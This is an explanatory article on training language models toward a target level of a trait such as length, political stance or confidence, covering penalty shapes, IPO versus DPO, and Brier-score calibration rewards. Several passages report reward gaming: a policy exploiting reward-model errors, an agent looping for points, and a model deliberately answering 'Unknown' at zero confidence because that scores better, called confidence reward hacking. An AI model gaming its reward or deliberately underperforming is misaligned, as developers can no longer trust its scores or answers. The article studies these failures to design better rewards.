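# Training AI systems toward a target level instead of a maximum

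## What it means to train toward a level

Training toward a target level means adjusting an AI system until some measured property of its behaviour reaches a chosen value, and then keeping it there. Engineers also call this value a setpoint. Being above or below it is an error. Most machine learning instead pushes a score as high as possible, which is often fine, for example when the score measures how many maths problems a model solves. But the target for a model's confidence lies somewhere in between the extremes, because a model misleads its users if it states every answer with certainty and is hardly any use to them if it hedges every answer.

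A household thermostat that learns to keep a room near a set temperature is a simple example of training toward a level. Lambert (2025) uses it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, to introduce reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. The thermostat can switch a heater on or off, and it earns one point only when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, it heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm. The range within 2 degrees of the target is called a band, and no correction applies inside it.

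The thermostat still maximises points, and any minimisation becomes a maximisation if one flips the sign. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) think the distinction is still meaningful. If a quantity cannot fall below zero, such as the distance from a target, minimising it has a known best outcome, while maximising an open-ended score does not. They connect this to Harry Klopf, who argued in 1982 that theories built on staying near a "desired operating point" were too limiting to explain intelligence. Klopf wanted open-endedness, but a known end is what one wants when training a system's confidence or political stance.

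### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It produces a response by sampling one token at a time. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. For each prompt, the training loop samples several responses from the policy and gives each one a numerical score called the reward. It then adjusts the model's weights so that responses with higher rewards become more probable and those with lower rewards become less probable.

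For a maths problem, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. No such program exists for tone or helpfulness, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to score responses as people would. People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If response A has reward $r_A$ and response B has reward $r_B$, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers A at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. When A's reward is one point higher, that chance is 73%. The chance depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward would fit the same human judgements equally well.

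A policy that chases this reward without restraint tends to find the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before the current training stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice the training code samples responses from the policy and averages how much more probable the policy makes them, in logarithms, than the reference model did. The full objective is

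$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to home. The penalty pulls toward wherever the reference model happened to be, which need not be anywhere near a level that somebody chose.

### Properties with two wrong directions

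Refusal is perhaps the easiest case to see. A chat model should decline some requests, and developers who push refusal upward get a model that declines too many. Lambert recalls several models from 2023 that reacted to single words. Asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a running program, one declined to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". (Lambert blames the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings as well as the training method.)

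Responses become too long when the reward keeps rising with length. People who compare answers quickly tend to find the longer one more thorough, and the model learns their average preference. The same kind of training can make a model sound too confident or not confident enough. Lambert lists hedging and self-doubt among the signs of overdone training in early chat models, along with verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

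Persuasive strength and political stance are harder to define, but developers set expectations for them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as one of the defaults. A model trained to follow that default as far as possible would be unable to convince an engineer that a bridge design is unsafe. For political stance, developers might score each response from 0 (fully on one side of an issue) to 1 (fully on the other) and aim for the middle.

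These properties all have a target somewhere between the two ends of the scale. The best share of correct answers, by contrast, is 100%, the top of the scale. A model can fall short of that but can't exceed it, so maximising the share works.

In every case, training responds only to the measured level, which is the score that a grader, classifier or formula gives the property. If a stance classifier scores bland left-leaning text as neutral, training can hold the measured level at 0.5 while the text still leans left.

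### Every response, the average, or the whole distribution

"Aim for 0.5" on a trait scored from 0 to 1 is ambiguous, because the target could apply to the average score or to each response. If one policy scores 0.5 on every response, and another scores 0 on half of its responses and 1 on the other half, both have a mean of 0.5. However, the mean squared distance from the target is 0 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second. That is the largest value possible on this scale, since each of the second policy's responses misses the target by 0.5.

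The mean squared miss equals the squared distance between the mean score and the target, plus the variance of the scores. A method that controls only the average, which can be done with a learned weight called a Lagrange multiplier, constrains the first term but not the variance. If the trait is political stance, a model that writes propaganda for a randomly chosen side can therefore meet a balanced target on average, even though none of its outputs is balanced.

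Sometimes, though, the average is the right thing to control. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) asked for text that is always about sports and mentions a female character half of the time. They call the sports requirement a pointwise constraint. It applies to every response, because a yes-or-no property can average 1 only if every response has it. The other requirement makes sense only over a collection of responses, since a single text either mentions a female character or doesn't. They call this kind of constraint distributional, and point out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores responses one at a time, encourages the pointwise view.

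Their label covers averages, but a target can also specify a whole distribution of responses, which asks for more. Suppose users ask a model for a random whole number from 1 to 10. The average should be 5.5. A model that alternates between 5 and 6 meets that average perfectly, and so does one that alternates between 1 and 10. Only a target that gives each number a tenth of the responses rules both out. (For a yes-or-no property the distinction vanishes, since the average fixes the whole distribution.)

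Averaging over prompts can also hide errors. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) argues that a model can satisfy a requirement on average and still violate it badly on inputs that are rare in the training data or hard to learn. For refusals, the paper sets requirements on each prompt instead of on the overall rate. The probability of a refusal must stay above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. If half the prompts were unsafe, a model that refused only the safe ones would have a refusal rate of 50%, the same as a model that got every prompt right.

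### Targets that stay put and targets that move

A developer who wants half of all stories to mention a woman can set a fixed target of 0.5. The right level for a model's confidence changes with its accuracy, because calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of some class of questions right, its stated confidence on them should be 60%. If further training raises its accuracy to 80%, holding its confidence at 60% would leave it 20 points too low. This is why work on calibration relies on proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best when stated confidence equals the true probability.

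The right response length also varies with the difficulty of the question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of models that write out reasoning before they answer, reports that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point, then declines.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on both sides of that peak. The easy set had questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod, that a separate model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. The hard set had reasoning problems and competition maths. On the easy set, every reasoning model used at least 100 tokens of thinking, and most used over 1,300. On the hard set, large models without a reasoning stage thought too little and often scored below much smaller reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, at 71.1% on a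 combined measure. Methods for correcting the balance often improved results on one set but worsened them on the other. This is roughly what we should expect from raising or lowering a single overall level when the target differs from question to question.

### Why not maximise and stop early?

If a trait starts at 0.2, the target is 0.5, and the available reward increases with the trait, an obvious shortcut is to train until the measured level reaches 0.5 and then stop. This takes little extra work, and people already do something similar for general quality. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a training run after several consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best saved version. In simulation, the rule stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs early.

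When training stops, the reward still favors a higher level of the trait. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a common training method that samples 16 responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has three responses, for simplicity, and the reward is the trait score itself, the top response gets +1.22 whether the scores are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 or 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The upward pressure is therefore just as strong when every response is already close to the target of 0.5. As Lambert notes, leading models now go through many rounds of training, so the level reached by stopping is only the starting point for the next round. If that round also rewards higher trait scores, the trait will rise further. An unrelated reward may shift it either way, because nothing in the later training is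 aimed at keeping it at 0.5.

The reward curve doesn't show when to stop, either. Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, using another language model as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the trained model on a separate test. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

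Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier measured the same rise and fall in an artificial setting, where a large reward model stood in for human judgement and the policy was trained against smaller models that imitated it. The large model's score followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and this peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. The coefficient $b$ changed with the size of the smaller model, so a stopping point calculated for one reward model is wrong for one of a different size.

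Quality may never peak and then fall as optimization continues. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward equal to true quality plus a constant is inaccurate but still ranks every response correctly, so using it to pick the best of many samples causes no systematic decline in quality. Training toward a level therefore requires measuring that level rather than waiting for quality to drop.

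A developer might instead tune the KL penalty so that training settles at the target level without being stopped. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the penalty affected the true score much as early stopping would. A single penalty setting also produces different levels on prompts where the reference model starts at different levels. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 when a response shows a trait and 0 when it doesn't. Setting $\beta$ to about 0.72 then multiplies the odds of the trait by four. If the reference model shows the trait 20% of the time on a prompt, the trained policy shows it 50% of the time. A prompt that starts at 50% ends at 80%, and one that starts at 5% ends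 at about 17%.

### Steady offset, overshoot and oscillation

A reward that peaks at the target doesn't keep pushing the level upward as a reward for the maximum would, but training may still not reach the target. For example, three training runs might start at 0.2 and aim for 0.5, with a measurement every hundred steps.

In the first run, the level is 0.2, then 0.35, 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.44. It settles 0.06 below the target of 0.5. A constant gap like this, which remains once training stops changing the level, is a steady offset. A KL penalty can cause one because it pulls the policy toward a reference model at 0.2 while the reward pulls it toward 0.5, so the policy settles in between.

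The second reads 0.2, 0.45, 0.62, 0.55, 0.5. It overshoots, meaning that it passes the target, and then returns to it. If the run had ended at the third measurement, or if there had been no correction, it would have stayed at 0.62, which also counts as overshoot.

The measurements in the third run are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, and they continue to alternate. Repeatedly crossing the target of 0.5 in alternating directions is called oscillation. The later measurements average exactly 0.5, but developers release one saved version, not an average over time. Any version they pick from those measurements will be off by 0.1, too high or too low depending on when they stopped.

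## Rewards and losses that peak at the target

The simplest way to encode a target is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a response misses it. If $x$ is the measured level of the response, $c$ is the target and $k$ is the weight of the penalty, then the quadratic penalty is $k(x-c)^2$, so doubling the miss quadruples the penalty. The absolute-value penalty is $k|x-c|$, so doubling the miss doubles the penalty. A band penalty is zero while $x$ is within some distance $w$ of the target, and usually grows by $k$ for each unit beyond the edge of the band.

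With a target of 0.5, a weight of 1 and a band of 0.1 on each side, a response at 0.9 loses 0.16 points under the quadratic penalty, 0.4 under the absolute penalty and 0.3 under the band penalty. A response at 0.51 loses 0.0001, 0.01 and 0 points, respectively. The quadratic penalty is nearly flat close to the target, so any other part of the reward that favors more or less of the trait can move responses off the target.

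*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to write like real users and uses a band penalty on response length. The penalty depends on the ratio of the response's length to the real user's. It is zero while the ratio stays within a set range and grows linearly outside it, with a steeper slope for responses that are too short, up to a cap (0.25 points in one domain and 0.40 in the other). The cap keeps the penalty for one very long response from swamping the rest of the reward. However, two responses beyond the cap get the same penalty even if one is much closer to the right length, so the penalty can't guide training back toward the range from there.

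### Where the level settles when something else pulls on it

Suppose the reward also contains a helpfulness score that rises by $s$ points for each unit of the trait. Training then maximises

$$s\,x - k(x-c)^2.$$

The slope of this expression is $s - 2k(x-c)$, which reaches zero at

$$x = c + \frac{s}{2k}.$$

For $c = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $k = 1$, the model settles at 0.6. More training won't remove this offset, because total reward is highest at 0.6. At 0.5 the penalty is flat and the helpfulness score is still rising, so moving up a little increases the total reward.

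A heavier penalty shrinks the offset but never eliminates it. Doubling $k$ brings the level to 0.55. Reaching 0.51 requires $k = 10$, at which a response at 0 loses 2.5 points, more than twelve times what the helpfulness score can add across the whole scale. A developer could instead set the target to 0.4 so that the upward pull raises the level to 0.5. That works if $s$ is known and the same on every prompt. If $s$ is 0 on some prompts and 0.4 on others, the model ends at 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second.

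The KL penalty produces an offset in much the same way. If the trait scores are normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence from the reference model is $(m-m_0)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $m$ is the policy's average score and $m_0$ is the reference model's. This adds a second quadratic penalty, centred on $m_0$ instead of the target $c$, so the policy ends at a weighted average of the two. For example, a run that starts at 0.2 and aims for 0.5 would stall at 0.44 if the reward's penalty were four times as large as the KL penalty at the same distance from its centre.

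The absolute-value penalty behaves differently because its slope is $k$ however small the miss. Below the target, the helpfulness score and the penalty both favour moving up. Above it, each extra unit adds $s$ to the score and $k$ to the penalty. The best level is exactly $c$ if $k$ is larger than $s$, so the developer doesn't need to know $s$ precisely. If $s$ is larger, the best level is the top of the scale. For example, with $s = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$, the best level is 0.5 when $k = 0.3$ but 1 when $k = 0.1$. A band with straight sides has the same threshold, except that when $k$ is larger the best level is the band's upper edge, because there is no penalty inside the band.

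Saying that training lands exactly on the target assumes that the model can give every response the same level. Suppose instead that responses vary in level and training can only shift them all by the same amount. A small upward shift adds $k$ per unit to the penalty for each response above the target and subtracts $k$ per unit for each one below. Training settles where the share above exceeds the share below by $s/k$. For $s = 0.2$ and $k = 1$, 60% of responses are above the target and 40% are below.

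### Penalising each response also penalises variety

Scatter has a cost of its own, because the average squared miss includes the variance of the responses as well as the distance of their average, $m$, from the target:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-c)^2] = (m-c)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x).$$

The first term is called the squared bias. A policy whose responses average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected penalty of $0.04k$, while one that scores 0.6 every time has a penalty of $0.01k$. Training therefore pushes toward the second policy, even though its average is off target.

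Pulling every response toward one target suits a property that should be at the same level in every response, but it works poorly when the right level depends on the question. A penalty with a 300-word target for every answer will lengthen the reply to "What is the capital of Peru?" and shorten an explanation of Peru's constitution. Giving each prompt its own target solves part of this problem, if somebody knows what the targets should be, but the penalty still narrows the range of responses to any one prompt.

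A developer who cares only about the average can penalise $k(m-c)^2$ and leave the variance alone. Training still needs a reward for each response, though. A small change to the policy changes this penalty by $2k(m-c)$ times the change in $m$, and $m$ is simply the expected value of $x$. So the training signal is the same as if each response earned

$$-2k(m-c)\,x,$$

with $m$ measured on the current batch and held constant during the update. Say the average is 0.4 and $k = 1$. Each response then earns $0.2x$, and one that scores 0.9 beats one that sits right on the target. Once the average has climbed to 0.6, each response earns $-0.2x$ and the ordering flips.

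Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the present error. It leaves the same steady offset as before. The correction is zero at the target, so under a constant upward pull of $s$, the level settles $s/(2k)$ above the target, where the correction balances the pull.

The common training method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which causes a problem if this term is the only reward. The division keeps only the term's sign, so the correction stays at full strength up to the target and reverses at full strength just past it. For the correction to fade as the error shrinks, the developer has to apply the coefficient after the division or combine the term with other rewards that set the scale.

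### Reward shaping in the strict sense cannot set a target

Practitioners often call any extra reward term "reward shaping", including penalties like these. The term also has a strict meaning, which comes from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an additional

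$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

When $\gamma = 1$, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once over a whole response, so only the last and the first remain. If finished responses have potential zero, as is conventional, the total is $-\Phi(\text{start})$ for every response to a prompt, and adding the same amount to every response can't change which one is best.

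A developer could try to encode a target this way by using the potential $\Phi = -k(x-c)^2$, where $x$ is the stance of an unfinished draft and $c$ is neutral. The draft gains reward as it moves toward neutral and loses reward as it moves away. The potential returns to zero at the final step, which cancels all these gains and losses. If the developer instead lets the finished response keep its potential, the rewards add up to the ordinary quadratic penalty plus a constant. The optimum then moves, but the guarantee no longer applies.

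The theorem also shows that an added reward without this form may change the optimal policy, unless it only rescales the original reward or one knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues used this to explain some well-known failures. In one early experiment, an agent earned points for riding a bicycle toward a goal but lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in a loop, collecting points indefinitely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

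Potential-based shaping can speed up learning by giving the learner a head start. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that starts from different Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow each action. If the initial estimates come from the potential, both learners make the same updates throughout.

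Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robots have learned from plain extra rewards without the guarantee. Their designers may have wanted faster learning and accepted the risk of changing the optimum, whereas designers who set a target intend to change it.

### Response length, the cleanest measured case

Length is the best test of how well a reward that peaks at a target works, because a program can count words or tokens exactly and a prompt can include the target number.

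Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and added an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens" to each maths problem. They drew the requested length at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for a response of $n$ tokens was

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

so a right answer was worth one point and a miss of 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. This is the absolute-value penalty, and the condition that $k$ exceed $s$ has a concrete meaning here. Going 100 tokens over the limit pays off only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than three percentage points. On the hardest problems it might, and the reward would then favour running over. Below the target, the reward favours filling up the space even when a shorter solution is already right.

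After 700 training steps, the average output length on maths problems was within about 3% of the requested length. Accuracy was about 1% lower than for the same underlying model trained without length control. The gap came mostly from competition problems on which the unconstrained model could write very long solutions.

The 3% is an average, and individual responses missed by much more. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 18.4%, so nearly all of the error was variance. Over another 500 steps, the average error barely changed, at 3.2%, but the pressure against scatter cut the root mean square error to 10.0%. Accuracy fell slightly at the longer budgets, which Aggarwal and Welleck think happened because stricter adherence left the model less room to write at length on hard problems.

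Length control was less accurate outside maths. On general-knowledge questions the average length was off by 41%, close to the root mean square error of 43%, so the error was mainly bias. The errors were largest at long budgets, where extra reasoning does little for this kind of question. The additional training, still on maths, reduced the average error to 24%. A reward can make the target optimal on the prompts it scores, but how far the behaviour carries over to other prompts has to be tested.

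Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version that treats the number as a ceiling. A correct answer gets more reward the further it is under the limit, and a wrong answer gets none. This version matched the unconstrained model's accuracy, often with as little as half the tokens of the exact-length version. Much of the exact target's disadvantage therefore came from requiring the same length on easy and hard problems. The South Korean company Naver used both rewards on its own reasoning model. Its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, to teach the model to control its output length, then about 100 steps with the ceiling, to shorten the output where possible.

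Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, measured the miss relative to the request. Their reward is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|n - n_{\text{target}}|}{n_{\text{target}}}\right),$$

with lengths in words. Ten extra words cost 0.1 points on a 100-word request and 0.01 on a 1,000-word request, whereas the reward in L1 charges the same for ten extra tokens at any length. The relative version has a flat region too. Any response more than twice as long as requested scores zero, and if all four sampled responses to a prompt are that long, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

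They trained four models with this reward alone. They also tested their full method, LARFT, which adds a second task of counting the words in the model's own earlier outputs. The table shows how far responses deviated from the requested length on the LIFEBench benchmark, and the models' scores on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions.

| Model | Length deviation before | Length reward alone | LARFT | IFEval before | Length reward alone | LARFT |
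|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 73.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% | 80.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% | 81.2 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% | 85.9 | 73.4 | 81.4 |

The length reward roughly halved the deviation on three of the models, and the counting task reduced it further on all four. Both methods use the same reward, so the error left by the reward alone can't all come from the reward's shape. Some of it seems to come from the models being bad at keeping track of length. Training with the reward alone also plateaued early. Policy entropy, which measures how spread out a model's choices are, fell quickly, leaving fewer different lengths to compare.

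The side effects vary a lot between models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 12.5 points on IFEval when trained on the length reward alone, while the smallest Qwen model gained a point. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, the same Llama model fell from 82.5 to 74.5 on grade-school maths problems with LARFT, although they describe the method's effect on knowledge, science and maths tests as negligible, with a maximum drop of 2.02 points.

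Controlling length during generation doesn't require retraining the model, so it avoids this kind of damage to its weights. In *Length Value Model* (2026), a separate model predicts how much text will follow each candidate token, and the system picks the candidate whose prediction best fits the remaining budget. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's length deviation fell from 71% to 44% on a version of LIFEBench that counts tokens, so these figures aren't comparable with the word-based ones in the table. A developer who only needs to control total cost may not need a target for each response. *LACONIC* (2026), for example, uses a learned weight to keep the average length near a budget.

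### A finite margin: IPO and DPO

A peak at a finite value can also go into a loss that trains directly on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, $y_w$ (the one people preferred) and $y_l$ (the other one). Define the margin

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

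which is how far training has shifted the log-odds toward the preferred response, compared with the reference model. DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta h}}.$$

This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. The push toward a larger margin gets weaker and weaker but never reaches zero or reverses. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed an alternative called identity preference optimisation, or IPO:

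$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

This is the quadratic penalty again, with a target margin of $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, and reaching it multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 148.

In their two-response example, the reference model gives each response a probability of one half, and people always prefer the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 1, however heavily the developer weights closeness to the reference model. IPO stops at $1/(1+e^{-1/(2\tau)})$, which is 62% for $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% for $\tau = 0.1$.

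People rarely agree so completely, but a dataset often records a single judgement per pair, so a preference that 80% of people share looks unanimous. The standard formula for turning preferences into rewards can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this in practice because the reward model doesn't fit the data perfectly and its rewards stay finite. With finite rewards and a KL penalty, the margin stops growing when it reaches the difference in reward divided by the penalty's weight.

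Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, tracked margins during the training of real language models. In their main comparison, DPO's margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while IPO's oscillated around its target of 5. On six further models, DPO's margin ended between 204 and 629, and IPO's again stayed near 5. On other datasets, IPO's margin never grew far beyond the target as DPO's did, but it still missed by a lot, ending near 0 on a full set of competition maths problems, at 8.5 on grade-school maths and at 1.1 on a coding benchmark.

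Wrong labels shift both methods. If people's choices are recorded backwards in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, IPO averages the conflicting targets and settles at $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$. With 20% of labels flipped, a target of 5 becomes 3. DPO, oddly, gains a finite stopping point from the noise, at

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

because the flipped pairs push back. When Xu and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, DPO's final margin dropped from 1,041 to 114. The formula gives 29 for their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, and they needed a scale factor fitted to the noise-free run to bring the two into line. They then built the same effect into a related loss on purpose, and the margin ended at 832 where the formula again gives 29. The margin is finite in both cases, but a developer couldn't have used the formula to choose its value.

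IPO's target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the trained model's log-odds should end at the reference model's log-odds plus the fixed margin. If the reference model favours the worse response by 8 in log-odds and the margin is 5, a perfectly trained model still favours that response by 3, or odds of about twenty to one.

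So far, IPO's finite margin has not produced better models than DPO. Xu and colleagues used default settings for both methods and found DPO ahead on IFEval by 0.9 to 1.6 points for all three models they tested. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned each method separately in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The two methods nearly tied on a summarisation task, with win rates of 91.2% for DPO and 91.4% for IPO. On a harder chat benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 19.0% and IPO 19.1%. Tuned learning rates and short runs probably stop DPO's margin from growing enough to do much harm, which would make this another case where early stopping has much the same effect as a target.

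Xu and colleagues saw a gain when they gave SimPO, a loss related to DPO that works without a reference model, a finite margin. IFEval scores rose by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points on the three models, though the smallest gain was within the noise. The same change to DPO lowered the scores by about one point on average.

The margin may be the wrong quantity to hold at a target. Because it is a ratio, it can stay at exactly 5 while both responses become less likely and the model shifts probability to text outside the comparison. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis. On a set of competition maths problems, they found a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy.

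## Calibrated confidence through scoring rules

The right confidence for an answer is the model's own chance of being correct. Unlike a target length, nobody can specify it in advance, and a grader sees only whether the answer was right or wrong. Proper scoring rules can still train a model toward this target because they score its stated confidence against the outcome, and the average score is best when the model states its true chance of being correct.

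The usual reward for reasoning training gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance like a mistake. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so training favours the guess. The reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so it does not discourage overconfidence.

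In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on correctness alone. Before this training, their version of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, had 25% accuracy on a set of maths problems and an average stated confidence of 95%. Afterwards, its accuracy was 67% and its confidence 99%, so it became less overconfident only because it got better at maths.

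On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy doesn't catch up in this way. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for correctness on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed, while its expected calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This error is the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy, measured within each of ten confidence bins and then averaged across them, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

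### Why the Brier score is best at the true probability

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and that term is zero when $q = p$. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70%, 0.25 if it is 50% and 0.30 if it is 100%.

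The absolute-value penalty works well for response length but not for confidence. If a model has probability $p$ of being right and states confidence $q$, its expected penalty is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. This is linear in $q$, so it is lowest at a confidence of 0 or 1. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore does best by claiming 100%. The penalty works for length because it compares the response with the target itself. The target for confidence is $p$, but the penalty can only compare $q$ with an outcome of 0 or 1, which matches $p$ only on average.

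The log score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The expected penalty is also lowest at $q = p$, but the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

The second term, $p(1-p)$, remains even when the model is honest, and it is largest at $p = 0.5$. A model can reduce this term by becoming more reliable, but it can also bring it to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

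### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues keep the correctness reward and subtract the Brier score from it. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer at confidence $q$ earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If the model honestly states its chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, which is less than the expected score of any honest attempt with some chance of success.

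They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, but they had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary the model's uncertainty. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level.

On ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both relevant paragraphs present, RLCR had an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.03, while training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an error of 0.37. In a separate run on 15,000 maths problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and the two methods' accuracies were nearly the same (72.7% and 72.9%). The improvement was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

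A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that individual confidences are informative. A model that is right 62% of the time and assigns 62% confidence to every answer has no calibration error. Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69, while the model trained on correctness alone scored 0.50, the level expected by chance.

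The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error rose to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays better

RLCR gives correctness and calibration equal weight. Tan and colleagues studied what happens when the Brier score has a different weight, $k$. The best expected reward, with honest confidence, is then

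$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, as before. With $k = 2$ it is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of getting a question right would score −0.08 on average by trying its best and reporting 40%. It would score 0 by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, so it does better by giving up. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

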